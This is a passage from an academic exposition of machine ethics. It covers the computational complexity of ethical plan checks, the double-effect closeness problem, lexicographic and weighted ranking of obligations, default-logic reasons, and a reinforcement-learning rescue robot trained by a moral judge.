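Each trolley plan contains one action, so any computer can check it instantly. Lindner and colleagues also worked out how quickly the amount of computation can grow for larger problems.

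The deontological test takes little computation because the program checks each action once, so a plan twice as long takes twice as long to check. The test therefore runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

Do-no-harm is harder because there are so many ways to remove actions from a plan. A plan with 10 actions has 1,024 subsets, and a plan with 40 has about a trillion. Given the right subset, a program can easily confirm that a plan is impermissible by running it once without those actions. Problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof like this make up the class *co-NP*. Do-no-harm is *co-NP-complete*, so it is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems.

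The proof converts a well-known logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a plan. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies all of them at once. In the plan, a harm is present from the start. There is an action for each letter that makes it true, and removing the action leaves the letter false. Further actions check the clauses. If every clause holds, the next action removes the harm, but the last action brings it back. The only way to end without the harm is therefore to drop the last action and keep a selection of letter actions that solves the puzzle. Anyone who can tell whether this plan passes do-no-harm can tell whether the puzzle has a solution. (In the printed proof, the action that should remove the harm produces it, which must be a slip.)

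The do-no-instrumental-harm test is also co-NP-complete, but it involves subsets of effects instead of subsets of actions. The double-effect test is co-NP-complete as well, because it includes the do-no-instrumental-harm test and its other four conditions are easy to check.

The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of co-NP and probably much harder problems. Showing that a plan is not the best available requires finding a better one, and the shortest better plan may be too long to write down in practice.

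The utilitarian test is as hard as planning. Take any planning problem, such as whether a fleet of trucks can deliver all its containers. Add two facts, g₁ and g₂, which are false at the start and worth 1 each when true, and give everything else a value of 0. The agent can make g₁ true at any time, but she can make g₂ true only after all the containers have arrived. Let the goal be g₁, and consider the one-step plan that makes g₁ true. This plan ends in a state worth 1, so the utilitarian principle permits it only if no state worth 2 is reachable, which is true only if the trucks can't deliver all the containers. A program that can determine whether this plan is permissible can therefore also solve the delivery problem.

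A similar argument works for the Asimovian principle. If "the containers have not arrived" is the only bad fact, then doing nothing is impermissible exactly when some plan would deliver them.

These results concern the worst case, and many actual plans are much easier to judge. But the results show that judging a plan can take far more work than carrying it out.

### The problem of closeness

Double effect depends on the difference between a means and a side effect, and philosophers have long doubted that anyone can draw this line. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, describes cave explorers trapped by rising floodwater because a fat companion is stuck in the mouth of the cave. They could blast him out with a stick of dynamite and claim that his death was a mere side effect, since they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that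 defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would have considerable difficulty explaining how close a harm must be to someone's aim to count as part of it.

This is the problem of closeness. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, explains that it seems to arise because intentions can be so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever needs to intend harm.

Foot distinguished some cases by whether the agent needs the victim to die. A tram driver who steers towards one man to avoid five would be glad if the man found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, and would not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". A judge who has an innocent man hanged to calm a mob needs him dead, and has to try again if the hanging fails. The program makes this comparison formally by deleting the death from the plan's effects and checking whether the agent still gets what she wants.

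By that standard, the person who pushes the man off the footbridge is more like the driver. She needs his body on the track, but if he survived the collision she would have no reason to kill him. The 2019 encoding gives the opposite answer only because deleting his death also puts him back on the bridge. If the modeller represents his position separately from whether he is alive, condition 4 holds, and the only remaining objection to pushing is that the act has a value of −1. If the modeller also treats the push as neutral, as Berreby and colleagues do, all five conditions hold and double effect permits pushing the man, even though the same things happen to everyone.

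Philosophers have had much the same argument about bombing. A terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* explains the objection that the bomber strictly needs the civilians only to *appear* dead, so their actual deaths could be an unintended side effect. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett concluded that careful analysis discredits the idea of intending something as a means. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* replies that something has to produce the appearance of death, and that the bomber chose killing when he could in principle have used holograms or mind-altering drugs.

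It is easy to encode either the view that the civilians' deaths are a means or the view that they are a side effect. Suppose the modeller has bombing make the civilians dead, and an event then makes them appear dead because they are dead. Deleting the deaths removes the appearance and the enemy's morale holds, so the deaths are a means. If the modeller instead lists "dead" and "appear dead" as two direct effects of bombing, deleting the deaths leaves the appearance in place, so they are a side effect. The program gives the correct answer for each encoding, but it can't settle the philosophers' disagreement about which encoding is right.

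Another definition of intention has the same problem. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends an outcome if a different action would have been as good for her as the one she chose, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If the big man were going to fall onto the track anyway, doing nothing would be as good for the agent as pushing him, so she intends him to be on the track. If he were instead going to die of a heart attack on the bridge, doing nothing would not save the five, so she doesn't intend his death. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues for even finer distinctions, on which someone can intend one thing without intending another that she knows to be equivalent. This would support Foot's cave explorers if they claimed that they intended to blow up the man blocking their exit but not to kill him.

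The choice of description has already caused trouble in a working system. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that used double effect to judge its own actions. During a fire at night, the house needed to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. The researchers who built the system had given "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights on" a value of −1, to represent the electricity used. The lights were a means to the evacuation, and double effect forbids bad means, so the house would not evacuate people. The researchers couldn't agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making the use of electricity a side effect by treating it as a further consequence of the lights being on, which is the same change that makes it permissible to push the man off the bridge.

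## How the ranking of obligations fixes the verdict

In a moral dilemma, every plan available to the agent breaches some obligation. A test that forbids all breaches therefore rules out every plan, as the Asimovian principle does in the trolley cases, but the agent still has to do something. The usual remedy is to rank the obligations and pick the plan that does best by that ranking.

Suppose a woman will die without a medicine that her neighbour owns, and her brother Ben is deciding what to do. If he waits, he breaks the duty to preserve life (L) once. If he takes the medicine openly, he breaks the duty to respect property (P) once. If he gets the neighbour to hand it over by telling three lies, he breaks the duty of honesty (H) three times.

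| Plan | L | P | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deceive | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Ben can meet any two of these duties but not all three. If he could buy the medicine, that plan would have a zero in every column, and he would have no dilemma or need for a ranking.

### Lexicographic comparison

A program using lexicographic comparison first compares two plans on the highest-ranked obligation. It considers each lower-ranked obligation only if the plans are equal on all those above it, just as a dictionary orders two words by their second letters only if their first letters are the same.

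Formally, number the obligations from 1 (highest) to n (lowest), and let vᵢ(π) be the number of times the plan π breaks obligation i. Each plan then has a vector of violations:

v(π) = (v₁(π), v₂(π), …, vₙ(π))

The plan π is better than π′ if, for some k,

vₖ(π) < vₖ(π′), and vᵢ(π) = vᵢ(π′) for every i < k

Under the ranking L, P, H, waiting has the vector (1, 0, 0), taking has (0, 1, 0) and deceiving has (0, 0, 3). Waiting drops out at L. Taking drops out at P, so Ben should deceive the neighbour. The other five rankings work the same way:

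| Ranking, highest first | Drops out first | Drops out second | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, P, H | wait | take | deceive |
| P, L, H | take | wait | deceive |
| L, H, P | wait | deceive | take |
| H, L, P | deceive | wait | take |
| P, H, L | take | deceive | wait |
| H, P, L | deceive | take | wait |

The best plan is always the one that breaks the lowest-ranked duty, because each plan breaks exactly one duty, no two plans break the same one, and each higher-ranked duty rules out the plan that breaks it. Swapping the top two duties therefore doesn't change the verdict. The number of lies would matter only if Ben had another plan that broke the duty not to lie, such as getting the medicine with a single lie.

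The result also depends on which violations the modeller lists. Someone might object that getting the medicine by fraud also violates the neighbour's property rights, which would change the vector for deceiving from (0, 0, 3) to (0, 1, 3). Deceiving would then be no better than taking the medicine on any duty and worse on honesty, so it could not be the best option under any ranking. Ben should then take the medicine if L ranks above P and wait if P ranks above L, wherever H ranks.

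Engineers use the same comparison for self-driving cars that can't obey all their rules at once. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that approaches a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. A path that stays in the lane and gets stuck has the vector (0, 5, 0), and one that overtakes and then returns to the lane has (0, 1, 1). The car should overtake, because the two paths are equal on collisions and overtaking makes more progress.

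### Values as temporal formulas

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), Grandi, Lorini and colleagues combine ranking with a richer way of stating what an agent ought to do. They write each value as a formula in linear temporal logic, which describes how things develop over time. Its main operators are G ("at every moment from now on"), F ("at some moment"), X ("at the next moment") and U ("until"). For example, "G not dangerous" is true of a plan if nothing dangerous ever happens. Such formulas catch temporary harms, like a broken arm that heals, which a test of the final state can miss.

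A *moral problem* in this framework consists of a set of values Ω, a description γ of what each action does, and a starting state s₀. It is a *moral conflict* if no plan of any length satisfies every value in Ω. This is broader than a moral dilemma, because the values may be as trivial as not leaving doors open, and a single value that the agent can't satisfy is enough for a conflict.

Some conflicts depend on the circumstances more than others. Anna's conflict between lunch and the hospital depends on the starting state, since it would not arise if she had a brother with a car. Grandi and colleagues call a conflict *physical* if it arises from every starting state, given what the agent's actions can do. They call it *logical* if it arises no matter what the actions can do, as with the values "go to lunch" and "do not go to lunch".

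An agent in a conflict can drop values until she can satisfy all the rest. The smaller set is a *contraction*. This alone gives her no guidance, because every plan produces a contraction, namely the set of values it happens to satisfy. Grandi and colleagues therefore look for contractions that give up as little as possible. They define "as little as possible" in two ways:

- By inclusion, no other contraction keeps all the same values and at least one more.
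- By counting, no other contraction keeps a larger number of values.

In Ben's case, waiting keeps P and H, taking keeps L and H, and deceiving keeps L and P. All three contractions are minimal by both definitions, so Ben still has no verdict. There is also no verdict if the only two values are not killing humans and not leaving the door open, and the agent can satisfy only one of them.

Grandi and colleagues solve this by sorting the values into ranked levels, Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on. The program compares two plans on the values in Ω₁ that each satisfies, and moves to Ω₂ only if the plans tie on Ω₁. With L, P and H on separate levels in that order, Ben should deceive, as before. They also prove that a plan that is best under such a ranking never gives up a value needlessly, because the set of values it satisfies is a minimal contraction. Each formula is either true or false of a plan, so three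 lies break "never lie" no more than one lie does. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that an agent can satisfy to different degrees.

A year later, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi, Lorini and Parker showed that reordering an agent's values can change what it should do. A childcare robot has one toy and looks after two children. Its values are that each child should have at least one toy, that nobody should take a toy from anyone else, and that the children should have equal numbers of toys. If the values rank in that order, the robot should give the toy to one of the children. If the first and third swap places, it should keep the toy, since the children are equal when neither has one.

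A program can compare two given plans in polynomial time by running both and checking each formula. Deciding whether a moral problem is a conflict is PSPACE-complete, because it amounts to ordinary planning, with all the values combined into a single goal and a search for any plan that reaches it. It is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether a contraction is minimal by inclusion, or whether any plan up to a given length beats the current one. So a program can quickly find the best of Ben's three plans, but it may need a very long time to rule out a fourth plan that breaks no duty.

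### Weights that imitate a ranking

Instead of ranking the duties, Ben could give each one a weight and add up the weighted breaches. Suppose the weights are L = 5, P = 2 and H = 1. The total is then 5 for waiting, 2 for taking the medicine and 3 for deceiving, so he should take the medicine. Under the ranking L, P, H, he should deceive, even though the weights put the duties in the same order of importance. The verdicts differ because three lies add up to more than one theft. With weights of 8, 4 and 1, the totals are 8, 4 and 3, and deceiving is best again.

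In general, weights reproduce a ranking if each weight is greater than the largest total that all the lower-ranked obligations could add up to:

wₖ > the sum of wⱼ × mⱼ over every obligation j ranked below k

Here mⱼ is the largest number of times any plan could break obligation j. To see why this works, take two plans that first differ on obligation k. The better plan breaks k at least one fewer time, which saves at least wₖ. Even if it does as badly as possible on every lower-ranked obligation, it loses less than wₖ on them.

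In Ben's case, H has a weight of 1 and a maximum of three breaches, so P needs a weight above 3. If P has a weight of 4 and a maximum of one breach, L needs a weight above 4 + 3 = 7. The smallest whole-number weights that meet the condition are therefore 8 for L, 4 for P and 1 for H. Smaller weights may give the right answer for a particular set of plans. But if every combination of breaches is possible, the condition is necessary as well, since a single breach of one duty has to outweigh the maximum number of breaches of all lower duties combined.

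Halder and colleagues get the same weights by writing the vector as a binary number. H needs two binary digits because it ranges from 0 to 3, and L and P need one each. Waiting is then 1 0 00, or 8 in decimal; taking is 0 1 00, or 4; and deceiving is 0 0 11, or 3.

The condition also appears in Argelich, Lynce and Marques-Silva's *On Solving Boolean Multilevel Optimization Problems* (2009), which is about upgrading software on Linux computers. In one of their examples, installing the program the user wants has a weight of 8, keeping an installed program has a weight of 4, and leaving out each of three unnecessary extras has a weight of 1. They found that large weights can slow solvers down or stop them from solving the problem. The alternative is to find the best achievable result at the highest level, fix it as a requirement, and move on to the next level. On one upgrade problem, a solver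 took about 276 seconds with the original weights and 13 seconds when it worked through the levels in turn.

For self-driving cars, a single score can work better than solving level by level, because each level adds another difficult problem. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) therefore turns the whole ranking into one score. The reward for obeying a rule slightly more than doubles with each step up the ranking, so it always exceeds the rewards for all the lower rules together. If there are three rules, a path that obeys only the highest one scores better than a path that obeys only the other two. Some planners similarly turn ranks into action costs.

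A weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic order only if the number of breaches has an upper limit. Otherwise, whatever weight P has, enough lies will outweigh it. When violations vary continuously, like speed or distance, generally no formula, however complicated, can turn a lexicographic order into a single number.

A strict ranking also means the modeller doesn't have to set exchange rates between unlike goals. *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* (2026) assigns home-care visits by putting continuity of care first, overtime second and compatibility third. If the three were added into one score instead, the modeller would have to decide how much overtime an extra unit of continuity is worth.

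### Ranked obligations in answer set programming

Answer set programming can express either rankings or weights. An ordinary rule excludes any solution that violates it. A *weak constraint* only adds a penalty, and carries a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total penalty on the highest level, then on the next, and so on. In a widely used notation, which *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) also uses, Ben's problem takes four lines:

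```
1 { do(wait); do(take); do(deceive) } 1.
:~ do(wait).     [1@3]
:~ do(take).     [1@2]
:~ do(deceive).  [3@1]
```

The first line means that Ben does exactly one of the three things. In the square brackets, the weight comes before the @ and the level after it, with higher numbers for more important levels. The program returns "deceive", as the ranking L, P, H requires. The modeller can get any of the other five rankings by changing only the levels. If all three constraints have the same level and weights of 5, 2 and 3, the program adds up the penalties and returns "take".

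*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) applies this method to a series of standard puzzles about obligation. One closely resembles Anna's case: someone has agreed to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The constraint for helping the child is on level 3 and the one for dinner is on level 2. An ordinary rule prevents her from doing both. The solver returns a single answer, in which she ought to help the child. In standard deontic logic, by contrast, two contradictory obligations would make everything obligatory.

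Hatschka and colleagues also give a procedure for setting the levels. The modeller lists which obligations outrank which. Obligations that outrank nothing go on level 2, since the basic rules of the encoding use level 1. The modeller then removes these from the list, puts the obligations that now outrank nothing on level 3, and continues until none are left.

Assigning obligations to levels can introduce priorities that nobody chose. Suppose Ben is sure that L outranks P but has no view about H. Neither P nor H outranks anything, so both go on level 2, and L goes on level 3. L now outranks H, although Ben never said so. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes all obligations comparable, and that some systems of norms may need solutions that are not comparable.

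### Worst violations, ties and incomparable plans

Another way to compare plans is by the worst breach in each, which makes a hundred lies no worse than one. Suppose a single breach of L, P or H has a severity of 5, 2 or 1 respectively. The worst breach then scores 5 for waiting, 2 for taking and 1 for deceiving, so deceiving is best. Adding up the severities of all the breaches in each plan favours taking instead.

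*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) combines this idea with ranking. Several rules can share a priority level. The program compares two paths by their largest violation scores on the highest level that either path violates, and moves down a level only if these scores are equal. If Ben puts L on the top level and P and H together below it, the top level rules out waiting. On the lower level, taking has a largest score of 1 and deceiving has 3, so he should take the medicine.

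Putting duties on the same level can also leave plans tied. Each of Ben's three plans breaks one duty, so if all three duties share a level and the program only counts broken duties, the plans are equally good. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) gives an example of this kind of value base, with five tasks on a single level. A program that has to act can break the tie at random.

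Some obligations may not be ranked against each other. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) allow for this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, which describes the system they developed for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a set of rules in which some pairs may be unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. When the rules form a single ranked list, this is the same as lexicographic comparison.

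Suppose Ben ranks L above both P and H but doesn't rank P against H. Taking does worse than waiting on P but better on L, which ranks higher, so taking is better than waiting. Deceiving is better than waiting for the same reason. But taking does worse than deceiving on P, deceiving does worse than taking on H, and neither does better than the other on L, the only duty ranked above P or H. Neither is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable.

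Incomparability is different from a tie. If the weights are 8, 3 and 1, taking and deceiving tie with a total weight of 3 each. If Ben finds that he needs only two lies, deceiving wins. Under the partial ranking, the two plans remain incomparable even with one lie fewer. A partial ranking is therefore a natural way to model a genuine dilemma, in which neither obligation overrides the other.

The example of a childcare robot with one toy shows how the choice of rule can decide whether two plans tie or are incomparable. Giving the toy to Adam satisfies the value that Adam has a toy, and giving it to Beth satisfies the value that Beth has one. The plans tie if they are compared by the number of values satisfied, but they are incomparable by set inclusion because neither satisfies everything the other does. Sophie's choice between her children has the same structure.

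Censi and colleagues see incomparable outcomes as an advantage because they leave later designers or regulators free to settle the details. In one of their examples, a car passing an obstacle can either stay in its lane and pass too close, or keep its distance and cross the line. The basic rulebook leaves the choice open. When they ranked distance above lane-keeping, the planner crossed the line, and when they reversed the order, it stayed in the lane. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They thought that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

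### Can one small breach outweigh many?

The main objection to a strict ranking is that it makes the smallest breach of a higher duty outweigh any number of breaches of a lower one. If Ben ranks the duties L, P, H, he should tell three lies to avoid taking the medicine openly, and he should tell three thousand even if the medicine is a single cheap tablet. Ross would have rejected such a ranking because he denied that one kind of duty always overrides another.

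The problem is worse when violations vary continuously. Halder and colleagues give the vectors (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first is lexicographically better because it is 0.001 lower on the first rule, although it is far worse on the second. Exact ties are rare with such measurements, so the lower-ranked rules might hardly ever affect the result.

The ranking of obligations also changes what actual systems do. In a test by Censi and colleagues, the planner detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead and cannot avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and the impact is slower. When avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits a vehicle that is driving the wrong way, even though the impact is faster.

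Hatschka and colleagues report a milder case, using the video game Pac-man with a rule against eating the blue ghost. Over 1,000 games, their program ate about one blue ghost and won 90.6% of its games, while an earlier system ate about ten and won 94%. They think their program probably won less often because it ranks avoiding the blue ghost above winning. Whether this is a fault depends on how much the rule matters compared with winning.

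One reply is to use thresholds, so that small differences don't count. Halder and colleagues sort violations into bands, so exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h might fall into the same band, while exceeding it by 10 km/h falls into a higher one. This deals with 3.005 and 3.006, but it would not help Ben. In their scheme, zero violation has its own band, so even a trivial theft counts as worse than none. To change the verdict, Ben would have to treat taking a cheap tablet as no breach of property.

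Bands can also reverse the original order of two plans, because a lower-ranked rule decides between plans that fall into the same band. Halder and colleagues tested 10,000 random scenarios and found that narrower bands bring the results closer to those of the exact ranking. But the narrower the bands, the more the verdict again depends on tiny differences.

Ignoring any difference below a fixed amount can make the ranking circular. Suppose Ben prefers to steal less, but ignores differences of less than $10 and then prefers the plan with fewer lies. Plan A takes nothing and needs three lies, plan B takes $6 worth and needs two, and plan C takes $12 worth and needs one. Ben prefers B to A and C to B, but he also prefers A to C because the $12 difference is too large to ignore. Sorting thefts into fixed bands by value avoids the circle, although two thefts that differ by a cent can then fall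 in different bands.

A different reply is that the ranking should depend on the situation. *Normative implications* (2025) gives the example of a hospital where doctors normally see patients in order of arrival, but in order of urgency when it is overcrowded. Grandi and colleagues built a version of this into their 2022 framework. Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. Avoiding danger ranks first and avoiding annoyance second. The robot's goals, to arrive and to arrive without delay, can be moved up or down the ranking.

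On a routine delivery, the robot's goals rank last, so it asks instead of sounding its horn. If a patient in surgery needs the blood, the goals rank above avoiding annoyance, and the robot sounds the horn. Near the operating theatre, it asks even when the blood is needed for surgery, because avoiding danger still ranks first.

Letting the ranking depend on the situation seems right for the robot, but it moves the difficulty to the rule that selects the ranking. Any of Ben's three plans can be the best, depending on the ranking, so whoever decides which ranking applies to his situation also decides what he should do. Within each situation, the ranking is as strict as before. Other systems rank the reasons behind obligations, and that ranking can also change from case to case.

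Weights answer the objection because the number of violations then affects the verdict. With weights of 5, 2 and 1, Ben should deceive if that takes one lie, but take the medicine if deceiving takes three. But if his only alternative to waiting required six lies, they would total 6 against 5 for waiting, so he should let his sister die. Raising the weight of L only raises the number of lies needed to outweigh it. Grandi, Lorini and Parker rejected weights because they wanted to guarantee that lesser values, such as politeness, could never override safety, however many there were.

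Levels and weights can also be combined. Hatschka and colleagues recommend putting obligations on the same level when several lesser ones can together match a greater one, and using weights within that level. Ben could put L on a higher level than P and H, and give P and H weights of 2 and 1. Waiting is then ruled out because it breaches L. Taking the medicine has a penalty of 2 and deceiving has a penalty of 3, so he should take the medicine. Avoiding lies or thefts, however many, could never justify letting his sister die. Many people would probably accept that verdict, but they may find it harder to accept that, if the modeller counts a slight risk to someone's life as a breach of L, avoiding that risk would justify any number of lies and thefts.

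## Ranking reasons instead of outcomes

Lexicographic comparison uses a ranking of obligations to compare the breaches in whole plans. A program can instead rank the reasons behind the obligations, without scoring plans. Anna's promise gives her a reason to go to lunch, and her mother's injury gives her a reason to drive to the hospital. If the second reason ranks higher and she can't act on both, she ought to drive to the hospital, and the program doesn't need to assign a value to a missed lunch.

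The philosopher John Horty proposed a logic for this kind of reasoning in a 2007 article, *Reasons as Defaults*, and developed it further in a 2012 book with the same title. His logic builds on default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 to handle conclusions that a reasoner may have to withdraw after learning more.

### Default rules and proper scenarios

A *default rule* has the form X → Y, where X is a reason for Y. For example, a reasoner may conclude "Tweety can fly" from "Tweety is a bird", but she has to give up that conclusion if Tweety turns out to be a penguin. In moral cases, X is a fact and Y is an obligation.

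A *default theory* ⟨W, D, <⟩ consists of background facts W, default rules D and a priority order <, where δ < δ′ means that the rule δ′ ranks above the rule δ. Some pairs of rules may be unranked. A *scenario* S is any set of rules from D that a reasoner might accept. Given a scenario, a rule δ is:

- *triggered* if W and the conclusions of the accepted rules together imply its premise
- *conflicted* if W and those conclusions imply that its own conclusion is false
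- *defeated* if some triggered rule ranks above it and has a conclusion that, together with W, implies that δ's conclusion is false
- *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated

Whether a rule is binding therefore depends on which rules the reasoner has already accepted. A *proper scenario* is one in which the accepted rules are exactly the binding ones:

S = Binding(S)

Someone who has accepted such a set has no ground within the theory for adding a rule or dropping one. (Horty's full definition also excludes rules that only support themselves, such as A → A, but this makes no difference to the cases here.)

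### The bridge example

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply this logic to a simulated robot that has to deliver a package across a river. The only way over is a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into someone on the bridge, it may push them in. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis, built the robot and tested it. It has two rules:

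```
δ₁:  someone is on the bridge  →  do not push them off
δ₂:  someone is in the water   →  rescue them
```

Suppose one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, between the robot and the drowning person. W contains both facts, and also the fact that the robot cannot meet both obligations. There are four scenarios to check:

| Rules the robot accepts | Binding rules with no ranking | Binding rules if δ₂ ranks above δ₁ |
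|---|---|---|
| none | δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ | δ₁ | none |
| δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | none | none |

A scenario is proper if the binding rules match the accepted ones. With no ranking, accepting neither rule fails because both are triggered and nothing opposes either. Accepting both fails because their conclusions together contradict W. Accepting either rule alone makes the other conflicted, so {δ₁} and {δ₂} are both proper, and the robot has two defensible verdicts. If δ₂ ranks above δ₁, it defeats δ₁, and only {δ₂} is proper. The robot should then go to the rescue, even if it pushes the person off the bridge on the way.

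The ranking matters only when the obligations conflict. If the person on the bridge is out of the way, the robot has to follow both rules.

Horty gives two ways of deriving obligations when there are several proper scenarios. On the conflict account, an agent ought to do whatever follows from at least one of them, so the unranked robot has both obligations and will breach one. On the disjunctive account, an agent ought to do only what follows from all of them, so the robot is obliged only to meet one duty or the other. People who deny that genuine dilemmas exist take the disjunctive view when they claim that Sophie's real obligation is to save one child or the other. Baum and colleagues also adopt this account, although their printed definitions seem to swap the two names. Their robot picks a proper scenario at random so that it doesn't stand still while someone drowns.

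### Outweighed and undercut reasons

A higher-ranked reason can outweigh a lower one, but a reason can also be *undercut*, which means it no longer counts as a reason. The philosopher John Pollock first drew this distinction. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) give the example of Eric, who reports that Tweety is a bird. If someone more reliable reports that Tweety is not a bird, her report outweighs his. If she reports instead that Eric can't tell birds from other objects, she provides no evidence that Tweety is not a bird, but Eric's report no longer counts as evidence that Tweety is one.

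Anna's promise can be outweighed or undercut. Her mother's accident outweighs it. Her friend would undercut it by phoning to release her, because the promise would then no longer be a reason to go to lunch. She has no obligation to go in either case, but Ross would expect her to feel some compunction and make amends only if the promise was outweighed. If her mother turns out to be unhurt, the promise binds her again, unless her friend has released her from it. Undercutting also matters in bioethics, for instance when a doctor has obtained a patient's consent by deceiving her.

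To represent undercutting, Horty gives each default rule a name, so that other rules can have conclusions about it. If one rule's conclusion is that a second is excluded, the second is not triggered even if its premise is true. A rule's conclusion can also be a ranking, such as "δ₁ ranks below δ₂", so the order of the rules can change with the circumstances.

Jonathan Dancy has argued that morality may have no general principles, because a fact that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. *Reasons as Defaults* applies default logic to this argument. A default theory can contain general rules and still give the same fact different force in different cases, so the variation alone doesn't seem to show that morality has no general principles.

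The bridge robot uses only the basic logic with a fixed order, so its reasons can be outweighed but not undercut. If the person in the water were a strong swimmer training for a race, the robot's reason to attempt a rescue should disappear. A programmer who wanted that result would have to change the conditions under which the simulation reports that someone needs rescuing.

### From obligations to movements

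The robot cannot carry out "Rescue them" in one step, because it can only move to a neighbouring square, stand still or pull someone out of an adjacent one. Baum and colleagues therefore identify each obligation with the sequences of movements that would fulfil it. At each step, the robot looks at the possible first movements in those sequences. Two obligations conflict if they share no first movement.

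Suppose the robot is directly above the person on the bridge, and the drowning person is further down. The robot must move down to rescue the drowning person, but it can avoid pushing the person on the bridge only by making some other move. No move meets both obligations, so the robot adds to W that it can't meet both.

In Dargasz's version, the robot learns these lists by trial and error. For the duty not to push, a neural network estimates which movement would push someone off and blocks it. The robot then chooses whichever remaining movement is best for its delivery. For the duty to rescue, a second network learns to get people out of the water as quickly as possible and selects exactly one movement in each situation. The duty to rescue therefore conflicts with any rule that forbids that movement, even when waiting a moment would do no harm.

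### Learning from a judge's corrections

The robot starts with no moral rules. A *moral judge*, which can be a person, a group or a program, watches what it does. When the robot breaches an obligation, the judge tells it the obligation and the reason for that obligation. The robot adds the corresponding rule if it's missing, and ranks that rule above every rule in the scenario the robot was acting on.

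For example, suppose the robot knows both rules but has not ranked them. It happens to pick {δ₁} and leaves the drowning person in the water. The judge replies that it should have rescued them because they were drowning. The robot already has δ₂, so it only adds the ranking δ₁ < δ₂, and the next time the duties conflict it will go to the rescue.

Dargasz used a program as the judge, with built-in rules that put rescuing first. After the networks were trained, the robot received corrections over 100 episodes and learned both rules and their intended order. Dargasz then tested it in 1,000 further episodes on a small map. It delivered the package every time and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone ended up in the water. It pushed someone off the bridge 44 times and detected a conflict between its duties in the same number of episodes.

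Dargasz compared it with a second robot that had no rules or ranking. This one learned from a single score that combined delivery, rescue and a penalty for pushing, with weights that put the moral goals first. It also made every delivery and every necessary rescue, but never pushed anyone. It had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the drowning person in time.

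So the 44 pushes seem to have been unnecessary. If the duty is to rescue people before they drown, the robot could have met both obligations by waiting, so there was no moral dilemma. The conflict arose because the rescue network treated the duty as a duty to rescue people as quickly as possible.

Dargasz replies that the score-based robot exploited a feature of one simulation. It had learned how long people take to drown there, and even walked to the spot where someone was about to fall in and waited. A robot in the real world would not have this information. But the reason-based robot had also learned details of its surroundings. In a pair of tests that moved the dangerous spot, it carried out 99 rescues in 396 episodes in which someone fell in, and the score-based robot carried out 61 in 791. The reason-based robot had a clearer advantage in being easier to repair, since Dargasz had to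 retrain only its rescue network, whereas the score-based robot needed new weights and complete retraining. On a larger map, calculating those weights did not finish within two hours.

Learning the correct rules did not guarantee correct behaviour either. In another test, Dargasz trained the robot with a person always standing on the left-hand of two bridges, then moved the person to the right-hand bridge. The robot's network did not detect the new danger, and in 1,000 episodes the robot pushed the person off 438 times without detecting any conflict of duties.

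### Does a correction justify a ranking?

Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it, and externally justified if the reasons there actually are favour it. When a robot follows its learned rules, its actions are internally justified, but for them to be externally justified, the judge who trained it must be right. A judge who ranked not pushing above rescuing could use the same procedure to train a robot that leaves people to drown, and its actions would be just as well justified internally.

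The experiments therefore show that a robot can learn a judge's ranking, but not that the ranking is correct. Dargasz accepts that proving it correct would require knowing the ethical truth, and defends putting rescue first as plausible for a judge who doesn't know how long people take to drown or how likely a collision is to push someone into the water.

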